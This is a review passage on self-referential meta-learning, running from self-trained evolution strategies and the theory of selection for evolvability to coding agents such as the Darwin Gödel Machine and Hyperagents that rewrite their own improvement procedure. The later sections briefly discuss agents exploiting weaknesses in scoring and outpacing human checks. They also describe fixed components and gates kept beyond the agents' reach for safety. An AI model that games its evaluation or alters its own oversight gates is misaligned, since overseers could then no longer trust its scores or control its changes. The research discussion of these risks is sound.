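1. Make 64 copies of the Transformer and add a little random noise to the weights of each.
2. Let every copy optimise the same randomly drawn tasks, which come from five test functions.
3. Keep the best trajectory and discard the others.
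4. Take one step of gradient descent that makes the original Transformer better at imitating that trajectory.
5. Reduce the noise very slightly and go back to step 1.

If one copy happens to shrink its spread at a better moment than the rest, its run ends with a better result, and the original learns to shrink its spread at similar moments. The next 64 copies start from this updated original.

Over three runs, the self-trained Transformer quickly outperformed a random Transformer on the test functions. It could also evolve one network to balance the pole in CartPole and another to classify small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. On Pendulum, where a controller has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, performance improved at first and then collapsed at both noise levels that Lange and colleagues tried. They say the training can be unstable and seems to jump between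 local optima.

Two features of the procedure could cause this. First, an ES draws its candidates at random, so the best of 64 runs may have succeeded through lucky draws rather than better weights. Imitating it then moves the Transformer in a direction unrelated to quality. Second, step 3 compares the copies only with one another. If all 64 are worse than the current Transformer, the procedure still imitates the best of them, and it cannot return to earlier weights. By contrast, the LES loop changes its outer optimiser only after an improvement, and the success-story algorithm of the 1990s undid changes that stopped helping.

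The collapse could also be a case of overfitting. Performance on Pendulum never influenced which trajectory survived, so the Transformer could have become better suited to the five test functions while losing the ability to train a controller. If results on the test functions did not worsen during the collapse, that would point to overfitting, which more varied training tasks might prevent.

This method is less self-referential than the LES loop. Step 4 is ordinary gradient descent, with a loss and a step size that people chose, although Lange and colleagues describe the method as learning without an explicit improvement algorithm. The Transformer generates the examples but never updates its own weights. To update them, it would have to search over hundreds of thousands of variables, and Lange and colleagues already report heavy memory use on problems with many variables.

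### Later learned strategies return to teachers

There seems to be no published replication of the LES loop or of self-referential distillation. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Modelization*, cite the instability of the 2024 method and conclude that it did not provide a reliable way to get beyond imitation. Their system, A2M, first imitates three existing optimisers of different kinds. It then runs on its own, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to improve the solutions it produces.

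On 120 combinations of test function and problem size, A2M had an average rank of 1.52 among 11 methods, and the released version of the Evolution Transformer had 5.95. Yao and colleagues did not try self-distillation, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether someone could stabilise it. Their tests of A2M's two stages are more relevant. The full system beat a version without the second stage on 110 combinations, and a version that skipped imitation and started from random weights on all 120. That suggests a random start handicaps large learned optimisers, at least when gradient descent does the outer training.

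*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) presents another optimiser, which learns from random trials and their scores, without teachers or self-training. It was competitive with tuned classical methods on 15 control tasks.

Wang and colleagues' optimiser, ABOM, needs no outer training. While solving a problem, it trains the networks that produce new candidates to produce ones closer to the best found so far. Without this training, it did significantly worse on 14 of 16 test functions with 30 variables. ABOM therefore changes how it searches as it runs, but the rule it uses to make those changes, AdamW, stays the same.

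### Networks that produce their own mutations

The closest successor to the self-referential LES puts the means of variation inside each candidate. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025), in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, use *hypernetworks*, which are networks that generate weights for other networks. Each of theirs generates the weights of a controller for some task, and it also generates random changes to a copy of itself:

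child's weights = parent's weights + mutation rate × generated change + small noise

The parent network also sets a separate mutation rate for each of its parts. In Schwefel's evolution strategies, each candidate carried its own mutation sizes, but a fixed rule altered them. Here the mutations also change the weights that determine them. The small noise is always present, so a family of networks that has reduced its mutation rate to zero can still recover.

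Schmidhuber's 1993 network used addresses because it could not have a separate output for each of its own weights. Pedersen and colleagues instead fix the final layer's weights at random values, so the network does not have to generate changes for that layer.

The test used a version of CartPole in which left and right swap at generation 600 and swap back at generation 1,000. In each generation, the ten best of 30 networks survived and had two offspring each. In all ten runs, the population produced a perfect controller again after both swaps, usually within a few generations. CMA-ES and four other evolutionary methods did not do so consistently. The networks differed more from one another after each swap, which fits with their having increased their own variation when needed.

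The test suits a method that can raise its mutation rate again. One rival was a genetic algorithm whose mutation rate only falls, and none of the rivals restarted its search when scores dropped, which would have been a simple remedy. But the amount of variation cannot fully explain the result, because a rival that evolves its mutation rates had far more variation than the hypernetworks and still failed to recover reliably. The hypernetworks may produce more useful kinds of change, or it may be easier to reverse a controller's actions by altering the network that generates it than by altering the controller directly.

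On a harder task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the hypernetworks passed 2,000 points, out of a possible 4,000 or so, within 1,000 generations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that generating a mutation with a network takes far more computation than drawing one at random, and that their hypernetworks grow quickly with the size of the controller. They also set the population size, the selection rule and the limits on each change by hand, after only preliminary experiments.

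## 2023: a theory of why populations select for higher-order learning

In the hypernetworks of Pedersen and colleagues, a parent's score depends on the controller it generates, so a good mutation rate helps only the parent's offspring. Since selection compares present scores, it is not obvious why it should improve a mutation rate, let alone the rule that changes the mutation rate. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, argued that a large population improves its ability to evolve without any separate reward for doing so. In 2023, Lu and colleagues extended the argument to every order of meta-learning.

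### Numeric Fitness World

Frans and Witkowski measure a candidate's *evolvability* by the expected fitness of its descendants after some number of generations and argue that meta-learning has the same aim.

Suppose red candidates score higher than blue ones but carry a gene that kills half their offspring. The blue ones can still spread over many generations, because a gene lasts only if the descendants that inherit it also do well. But several lines of descent have to survive long enough for the difference in offspring to matter. If only the best candidate survives each generation, a red one can win every time, even though half its offspring die.

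Having many copies of each type also helps. If one type should shrink by 7% and another by 10%, starting with ten copies of each leaves nine of each after rounding. Starting with 10,000 of each leaves 9,300 and 9,000.

To test the argument, Frans and Witkowski built *Numeric Fitness World*, where a candidate consists of two numbers, X and R. Its fitness is X. An offspring's numbers are

new X = X + 1.05ᴿ × A

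new R = R + B

where A and B are random draws from a standard normal distribution. R sets the typical size of a change to X, which is 1 when R is 0 and about 2 when R is 14. A candidate gains nothing from its own R, so any steady rise in R must come from its effect on descendants.

The experiment compared three versions, each with 1,000 offspring per generation. In the population version, every candidate's share of the population shrank by between 25% and 100%, depending on its rank, and candidates with less than a thousandth of the population disappeared. In the greedy version, only the best candidate survived. The third version ignored fitness. R rose steadily only in the population version, where fitness followed a roughly quadratic curve. The greedy version was ahead at first but later fell behind.

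In Numeric Fitness World, larger mutations are always useful in the long run because X has no upper limit. A second experiment used a grid with small squares of positive fitness separated by areas with none. Sixteen numbers in each candidate determined how far away its offspring landed. When the squares' values changed every ten generations, the population learned to leave most offspring in place and put others 9 or 10 units away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. The population learned to mutate as little as possible when the values never changed.

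The benefit was also mixed on a simulated robot arm. After 50 generations on a new goal, the population that had evolved on changing goals had an average fitness of −2.97, compared with −9.98 for one that started from scratch. But the population that started from scratch had the better top candidate, which scored −2.24 compared with −2.96. Frans and Witkowski suggest that the population evolved on changing goals had stopped mutating a part of the network that still needed improvement.

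### One survivor or several

Lu and colleagues replaced R with a list of meta-parameters. A candidate has numbers x₀, x₁ and so on up to xₙ, and its fitness is x₀. Each generation,

new xᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + noise

for every number except the last, which changes by noise alone.

*Top-k selection* keeps the k fittest candidates as parents. Lu and colleagues prove that it acts on meta-parameters of every order when k is greater than 1, but not on those above the first order when k = 1.

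With one survivor, all offspring start from the same parent's numbers. Their values of x₀ differ only by the noise added to x₀, and the offspring with the luckiest draw survives. The noise added to the other numbers is independent of that draw, so the survivor's higher-order numbers are no better than average. The same happens in each generation, so under the rule as written here, selection does not act even on x₁. If each offspring changes x₁ first and applies the new value to x₀ at once, as in self-adaptation, selection does act on x₁, but x₂ and everything above it still drift.

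For k above 1, suppose two survivors, A and B, are equal except that B is ahead by d at order m.

1. One generation later, B's offspring are ahead by d at order m − 1 as well. The lead moves down one order per generation and reaches x₀ after m generations.
2. Until then, both lines draw their scores from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to win places. Because there are at least two places, both lines may still be present at generation m.
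3. If both are present, B's line now has higher scores on average and wins more places. If only one line is left, it is equally likely to be A's or B's.

Averaged over all these cases, B has more descendants than A, whatever the value of m.

Here is a small case with k = 2 and two offspring per parent. The noise is just large enough to break ties.

| Generation | A's line (x₀, x₁, x₂) | B's line (x₀, x₁, x₂) |
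| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 2, 1) |
| 1 | (7, 2, 0) | (7, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (9, 2, 0) | (10, 4, 1) |

At generation 1, four offspring tie at 7, and chance picks two of them. Of the six possible pairs, one comes entirely from A, one entirely from B, and four have one offspring from each. With a mixed pair, B's line wins at generation 2, when its offspring score 10 and A's score 9. B's line therefore takes over with probability 5/6. With k = 1, breaking the tie at generation 0 would have eliminated one line, and B's chance would have been 1/2.

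The theorem guarantees an advantage but not a large one. In this example, the chance that both lines survive a tied generation is 2/3, so the advantage shrinks as the order rises.

| Order at which B is ahead by 1 | Chance that B's line takes over |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 51% |

Keeping more candidates helps because each line of descent tends to last longer before chance removes it. If k survivors have two offspring each and scores are tied, two randomly chosen members of the next set of survivors share a parent with probability 1/(2k − 1). That is one in three when k is 2 and one in 1,999 when k is 1,000. A population that has to improve its tenth-order numbers would therefore need many survivors, or a very long time for a weak bias to add up.

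Pedersen and colleagues give an example of why the runners-up matter. In a small navigation task, the best network in the first environment left no successful line of descendants. After the environment changed, the best network came from a parallel line that had split off earlier.

### How fast fitness grows

Without noise, repeated addition gives the fitness after t generations:

x₀ + t × x₁ + t(t − 1)/2 × x₂ + t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 × x₃ + …

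Each further order adds one power of t. If xₙ is constant and positive, fitness eventually grows in proportion to tⁿ.

In the self-referential version, the last number adds itself to itself:

new xₙ = xₙ + xₙ + noise = 2xₙ + noise

Apart from the noise, the last number doubles every generation. The number below it then grows by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it also roughly doubles each generation, and the same holds for every number down to x₀. In the next table, the last number starts at 1 and all the others start at 0.

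| Generations | Highest order 1 | Highest order 2 | Highest order 3 | Order 1, self-referential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |

The third order is behind at generation 3 because its last number takes three generations to affect the fitness. Once the last number acts on itself, extra orders add little, since repeated doubling eventually outgrows any fixed power of t. A single self-referential number can therefore replace any number of orders.

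Lu and colleagues report growth of order xⁿ, where x is the number of generations. That matches the formula if n is the highest order and the last number stays constant. But selection also acts on the last number, and if it raises that number by a steady amount each generation, fitness grows like tⁿ⁺¹. This still matches the reported growth rate if n instead counts all the numbers in a candidate, including x₀. A candidate with two numbers would then show quadratic growth, as Frans and Witkowski saw in their slightly different world.

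Doubling also works in the negative direction, so fitness falls faster and faster if the last number is negative. With one survivor, selection cannot control that number's sign, and early noise determines whether fitness rises or falls. With several survivors, lineages with a negative last number tend to fall behind and disappear while the number is still small.

### Simulations and forecasts

Lu and colleagues simulated this world with a population of 2,048 and 1,024 random seeds, comparing one survivor with two. As the theorem predicted, higher-order numbers improved when two candidates survived.

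Even with a single survivor, luck in x₀ alone raises fitness by about 3.4 standard deviations each generation, because the best of 2,048 normal draws is about that far above the mean. This gain stays the same size, while selection on higher orders makes later gains larger. With two parents and about 1,024 offspring each, the chance that both lines survive a tied generation is only about a half. Luck therefore determines much of any one run, and running many seeds helps to reveal the underlying bias.

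They also tested forecasting, where the population has to predict a quantity that changes with time t. A population without meta-parameters can only follow such a target, whereas one with a good x₁ can anticipate the next step. Higher orders improved the forecasts overall, but they did worse at predicting t itself, and the third order did worse on sin t. For t, the comparison covers only candidates with at least one meta-parameter, because the results include no figure for order 0.

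The formula for growth suggests why. To predict t, a candidate needs x₁ = 1 and every higher-order number at zero, so the extra numbers only add noise. If nothing corrects it, an error of 0.1 in x₁ puts the forecast off by 1 after ten generations, while the same error in x₂ puts it off by 4.5 and in x₃ by 12. The direction and curvature of sin t keep changing, so a trend in the third-order number may soon point the wrong way. Extra orders seem to help when the target has a trend to learn and selection can correct their errors quickly enough.

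### When variation has a cost

The theorem concerns numbers of descendants in a world where quantities add up and fitness has no limit. It does not show that a population will converge on a good solution, or that the gain from another order is worth the computation. Most training problems, unlike this world, have a best possible score. If the goal were to bring x₀ to 100, the self-referential candidate in the table would go from 63 at generation 6 to 127 at generation 7, then keep accelerating away from the target.

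A real optimiser also changes a model through a complicated function of the optimiser's weights, so a change to those weights rarely raises every later improvement by the same amount. In the additive world, a better meta-parameter also doesn't lower the score before its benefit arrives. Suppose instead that B had started one point lower in the earlier example, at (4, 2, 1). At generation 1 its offspring would score 6 against 7 for A's, so top-2 selection would give both places to A's line and eliminate B. Without that selection, B's line would have drawn level at generation 2 and led by two points at generation 3.

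Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found much the same in populations of self-copying computer programs, as reported in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. They first fixed the mutation rate at 15 different values and found that about 4.6 mutations per program per generation gave the highest fitness in the long run. When they let the rate evolve, it ended far below this value, whether it started above or below it. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness was 14.5 at the best fixed rate, compared with 4.6 and 1.2 for the two evolving versions.

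Programs with the best mutation rate competed against identical programs that never mutated, and lost all 50 contests within 40 generations. Most mutations do harm immediately, while useful ones take time to appear. Clune and colleagues suspected that the delay was long because the programs had to cross *fitness valleys*, where every intermediate version is worse than the starting point.

They tested this in a simpler world whose valleys they could control. With no valley or a narrow one, evolution found nearly the best mutation rate. With wide valleys, the rate again ended up orders of magnitude too low. In another set of contests, they removed the wait by placing one program with the best rate on the far side of a valley. The best rate then won 242 of 250 contests against a rate a quarter as high, up from 149.

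Evolved mutation rates were still too low when Clune and colleagues added a higher order by letting the rate govern its own changes. In the simpler world, they also varied how often the rate changed, an order-2 setting, over four orders of magnitude. This affected how quickly the rate reached its final value but not the value itself.

These results do not contradict the theorem, which assumes a landscape without valleys and no penalty for meta-parameters, but they are a strong reason not to expect its conclusion to hold in general. Vanishing mutation rates are also a practical problem. According to *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (2024), only candidates with very small mutation rates can survive many consecutive generations on a difficult problem, so the population often converges too early.

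*Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) gives a simple formula for the trade-off. If μ is a line's tendency to produce new variants, its success is

(1 − cμ) × μˢ

where c is the cost of disturbing a design that already works and s reflects how often exploration pays off. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ = s/(c(1 + s)), which is close to s/c when payoffs are rare. With s at 0.1 and c at 2, the best value is about 0.05. In this model, selection pushes the meta-parameter towards a finite value, whereas in Numeric Fitness World a higher R is always better in the end.

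The hypernetworks of Pedersen and colleagues, which varied more after each swap of the controls, behaved more as this model would predict. On the walking robot, where the task stayed the same, each run was stuck for a while at about 1,000 points, the score for standing still. When a run got past that score, the differences between its networks shrank sharply. A higher mutation rate helped find the new behaviour but then became a disadvantage.

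Higher orders may be most useful when nobody knows the right settings in advance. In *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods*, Coward, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried self-referential mutation in population-based training and in a method that evolves a curriculum for reinforcement-learning agents. It made both methods less sensitive to their initial settings. This benefit is more modest than accelerating growth, but it was shown on real training problems, and it resembles what the towers of step sizes achieved with gradients.

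*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) addresses whether an improved way of varying will suit future problems. It argues that evolution can improve future evolvability under the same conditions that let a learning system generalise from past examples to new ones. In its simulations, evolved gene networks avoided local peaks and found fitter designs. On this view, selection needs no foresight, but the future has to resemble the past in some way the population can learn.

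### Statistical limits on self-modification

In Lu and colleagues' setting, the score is the true fitness, but a learner usually has only a limited sample of data, which it can overfit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a learner that modifies itself can still rely on its sample. An earlier version appeared as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025).

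The theory's main condition uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, predictors that call every number above some cut-off positive have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but with two numbers, they cannot call the smaller one positive and the larger one negative. A family with a higher VC dimension can fit more accidental patterns and needs more data.

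Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from any data distribution if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the learner is not enough. Even if every version contains just one predictor, and so has VC dimension 0, a learner that can move through enough versions can still end up with a predictor that fits any sample perfectly. The 2025 version of the paper set the limit on each family of predictors separately, and the later version corrects this.

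If the learner changes only its update rule, the family of predictors stays the same. Three cases follow:

- If the family's VC dimension is infinite, no update rule can restore the guarantee.
- If it is finite and the learner always finds the predictor with the lowest training error, changing the update rule does not break the guarantee.
- If the learner uses gradient steps that may stop short of the lowest error, the guarantee depends on how far those steps can move it.

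For gradient steps, the expected gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data is at most

(2LG/m) × M × exp(βM)

where m is the number of training examples and M is the sum of all the step sizes. L and G limit how steep the loss can be, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. With L, G and β all at 1 and 10,000 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.0005 when M is 1 and 0.15 when M is 5. When M is 10, it is 44, which is meaningless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. A learner that keeps increasing its own step size therefore soon loses this protection. It may still do well on new data, but the bound no longer promises that it will.

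The bound also assumes that replacing one training example does not change the sequence of update rules and step sizes. This excludes a learner that chooses its update rule based on its training data, as the step-size rule of Baydin and colleagues does at every step. Such a learner can overfit its choice of update rule as well as its parameters, and the bound does not limit the extra overfitting.

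The other assumptions are also strict. The data must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the analysis covers changes to only one part of the learner at a time. The learner adopts a change when it can prove an immediate gain in utility. The Gödel machine's test looks further ahead, counting reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. These assumptions exclude Frans and Witkowski's grid experiment, in which useful mutation evolved only because the environment kept changing.

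Wang, Dorchen and Jin also prove that a learner will destroy its own guarantee if it can always enlarge its family without fitting its data any worse, and its utility function gives a bonus for larger families. Few people would deliberately write such a bonus, but according to the 2025 version, a learner may cross the boundary even without one if nothing limits the size of its family. Large models need not fail, however, since neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts.

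The proposed remedy is two tests, or gates. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new predictors must stay within a family whose size people fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the error starts at 0.30, cannot go below 0.10, and must fall by 0.02 each time, the learner can accept at most ten changes. More data can justify a larger family and allow further changes, but improvement cannot continue without limit as it does in the additive world, because error cannot fall below zero.

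In one experiment from the 2025 version, a learner with no limit on its family reached a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a learner with both gates. The guarantee also requires that the learner either cannot change the gates or can change them only in ways that preserve the same limit.

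## 2023 to 2026: language-model agents that edit their own improvement procedure

Genetic programming changes programs at random, whereas a language model trained on code can read a program and a log of its failures, then write a change meant to fix one of them. An early method, Evolution through Large Models, used a language model in place of random mutation. But agents in such systems do not rewrite the procedure that improves them, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out.

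Later systems rewrite some of their own improvement procedure. They change the *harness*, the text and code around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, but not the model's weights. Liu and colleagues call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", and warn that a series of better agents does not show that the improver has got better. A language model could in principle rewrite all four parts of the improver, but so far people have kept some of them fixed.

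### Improvers and mutation-prompts

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a hand-written improver, a short program that uses a language model to raise another program's score. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on itself:

new improver = improver(meta-utility, improver, language model)

The meta-utility measures how much an improver raises scores on ordinary tasks. Using it assumes that a program good at improving other solutions will also be good at improving itself, and that choosing the best result of a single round leads to good results over many. The objection to short unrolls also applies to the second assumption. In the experiments, useful self-improvements were rarer when the language model received an English description of the utility instead of its source code. Seeing the exact scoring method evidently helps, though it could also help a model exploit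 mistakes in the scoring. The language model and the meta-utility stayed fixed.

*Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves instructions written in English without changing the language model's weights. Each member of its population typically has two task-prompts, which tell the model how to solve a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which tells it how to rewrite task-prompts. The mutation-prompts also change and are inherited, much like the mutation sizes in Schwefel's evolution strategies, but they can describe new kinds of change as well as larger or smaller ones. The evolved prompts did better than the best existing prompting methods on common tests of arithmetic and commonsense reasoning.

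### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with coding tests and keep a growing archive of agents:

1. Put one coding agent in the archive. It consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
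2. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
3. Analyse the parent's code and test logs, and describe one feature that would make it a better coder.
4. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.
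7. Go back to step 2, for 80 rounds in all.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to this work, give the formula for a very similar way of choosing parents. Each agent's chance is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1/(1 + number of children)

where the midpoint is the average of the three best scores in the archive. With three agents, it might work out as follows.

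| Score | Children so far | Chance of being the next parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 29% |

The best agent has the lowest chance of being selected here because it already has seven children. Every agent keeps some chance, so the search can return to a line that looked unpromising.

On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing exact pieces of text. They had also begun making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

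The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. The best agent had scored higher, at 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Some drop is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench figure comes from at most 200 tasks, which also guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

The improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the latter scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

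Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, each new agent replaced the last, so one bad edit made every later edit harder. The archive avoids this problem and lets a line of agents go through a small drop in score on the way to a better one. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

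### Does better coding mean better self-editing?

The Darwin Gödel Machine never directly tests how well an agent improves agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents with higher coding scores are better at modifying themselves, because editing one's own code is a coding task. The version with a fixed editor stalled while the full system kept improving, which supports this assumption.

But an agent that edits itself also has to decide what to change, which is a different skill from making the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed, human-written prompt in step 3 for much of that decision. For SWE-bench, the prompt contains the parent's code, its log, and the tests hidden from the parent, along with a request for one general improvement. In the Polyglot experiment, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves and OpenAI's o3-mini to take the test. The score could therefore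 reflect tools that suited o3-mini but did little to improve self-editing.

*CATArena* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It had coding agents write game-playing programs and revise them over several rounds of a tournament. An agent's initial performance was only weakly related to how much it improved. Claude 4 led the first round of chess with a score of 0.90, then got worse. Revising a chess program and revising oneself are different tasks, but both require learning from past results, which an ordinary coding test may not measure.

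People fixed the prompt in step 3, the model, the benchmarks, the archive and the way parents were chosen. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They saw no harmful behaviour, but warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, the loop could make the resulting fault worse with each generation. As one remedy, they suggest adding a component that the agent cannot modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

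### Judging an agent by its descendants

A coding score measures an agent's present ability. The 2023 theorem about populations suggests that selecting agents on these scores can favour better improvers, but only weakly and after a delay. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia that includes Schmidhuber, more directly measures an agent's ability to improve. It judges each agent by the results of its *clade*, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. Ren and colleagues explain that the machine takes its name from Julian Huxley's idea of a clade.

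Suppose agent A solves 50% of its test tasks and agent B solves 40%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if they had the same number of children. But if A's descendants have solved 30 of 100 tasks and B's have solved 45 of 100, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to favour B.

This measure is unreliable for an agent with few descendants, so the system uses *Thompson sampling*, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw. After 9 successes in 20 tests, most draws would fall between about 0.35 and 0.55, compared with about 0.43 to 0.47 after 450 successes in 1,000. A clade with few tests therefore sometimes gets a high enough draw to be expanded again.

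The group also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate this value from the descendants produced so far, and a new agent has none. The estimate still matches the goal better than a single coding score does, and it resembles the evolvability that Frans and Witkowski measured. But the rule for choosing which agents to expand is hand-written, and Zhang and colleagues class the Darwin Gödel Machine and its derivatives as systems with a fixed mechanism at the top.

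### Hyperagents put the meta-agent inside the program

Outside coding, getting better at a task does not necessarily make an agent better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a poetry-writing agent, which could write better poems without getting better at changing its own code. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) had made a related objection in *Position*, that most self-improving agents rely on a fixed loop that people designed, which may stop working when the tasks change or the agent becomes more capable.

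*Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised that November) tries to remove the fixed loop. A *hyperagent* is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent carries out tasks, and the meta-agent rewrites the program, including its own code. Both start as simple as possible. The task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta-agent's whole instruction is to modify any part of the code at a given location. The meta-agent has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds remaining.

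The archive and parent selection work much as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The hyperagent does not get that system's hand-written prompt on what to look for, so it has to develop its own way of diagnosing its failures.

On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The next experiment combined two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the reward functions had to make the robot walk, but in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores, again over five runs.

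| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Initial meta-agent does all the editing | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with its fixed prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full version did significantly better than every other version except the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, and its lead over that one could be chance. So a hyperagent seems able to replace the engineering that people would otherwise do for each new subject, but nobody has shown that it does this better than people do.

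The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format and were all counted as wrong. At one point in a run, a hyperagent accepted 99% of the papers and still scored 0.49, so correcting the format alone could account for about two-thirds of the rise to 0.710. With the fixed meta-agent, at least three of the five runs ended at zero, so they failed to improve even at the elementary task of correcting the format. Repeating the comparison with an initial agent that already uses the right format would be informative.

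Without being asked, the hyperagents also built tools to track their progress. One tool recorded each generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored written notes, which recorded that generation 55 had judged papers too harshly and generation 66 far too leniently, and included a plan to correct this.

### A meta-agent moves to a new subject

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta-agents had learned something general by giving them a task they had never seen, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to gains that came many generations later. Each meta-agent then had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and could not change itself during that time. The researchers measured how much higher the best new grader scored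 on the test than the task agent it started from.

| What moved to the new task | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Only the meta-agent | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta-agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when they were moved in the same way. This is some of the most direct evidence in the field that a system has improved its ability to improve, because the experiment tests the improver separately from its products, on new work and with its code fixed. Most other experiments show only that the final solutions got better.

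The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial grader also scored zero because it used the wrong format, so some of the 0.620 must come from fixing that. A longer experiment suggests that the transferred skills mostly save time. After 200 rounds in which the meta-agent could change itself, hyperagents that started from the transferred ones reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

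One run started with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, and used a transferred meta-agent to improve its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions but recognised fewer of the fully correct ones. The gain is modest, but fixing a wrong format cannot explain it, because ProofAutoGrader already worked.

### The fixed parts of a hyperagent

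In the main experiments, hyperagents could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed to maintain safety, prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and keep the runs comparable. They accept that every real system has some fixed parts, but say that theirs leaves more open to change.

In one experiment, hyperagents controlled the choice of parents. They started from random choice and, in every run, soon devised a version of a well-known rule that adds a bonus for options with few trials. Across both tasks combined, the median score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents' rules became complicated and sensitive to their settings, which may be why they did not match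 the hand-written rule's score.

The paper says that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Even if the gain per round had risen, that would not have been enough to show acceleration, because an evolved agent may call the language model more often than its ancestors did and so use more computation per round.

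Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can check them. They kept the final test tasks hidden from the agents, but point out that this does not stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. The score may also measure the wrong thing. The paper-review agents learned to predict human reviewers' decisions, including any bias in them, and nobody measured whether the agents' own reviews were any good.

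### RSI-Opt rewrites the update rule during training

Coding agents can also work on a neural network's update rule, the original subject of self-referential meta-learning. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, October 2026) lets a language model change the optimiser during training. Training pauses 20 times, and at each pause the agent reads the recent losses, though it never sees the final score. It may then rewrite two programs, one that turns gradients into weight changes and one that produces diagnostic reports. A new update rule first runs for a short trial, and if it crashes, the old one returns.

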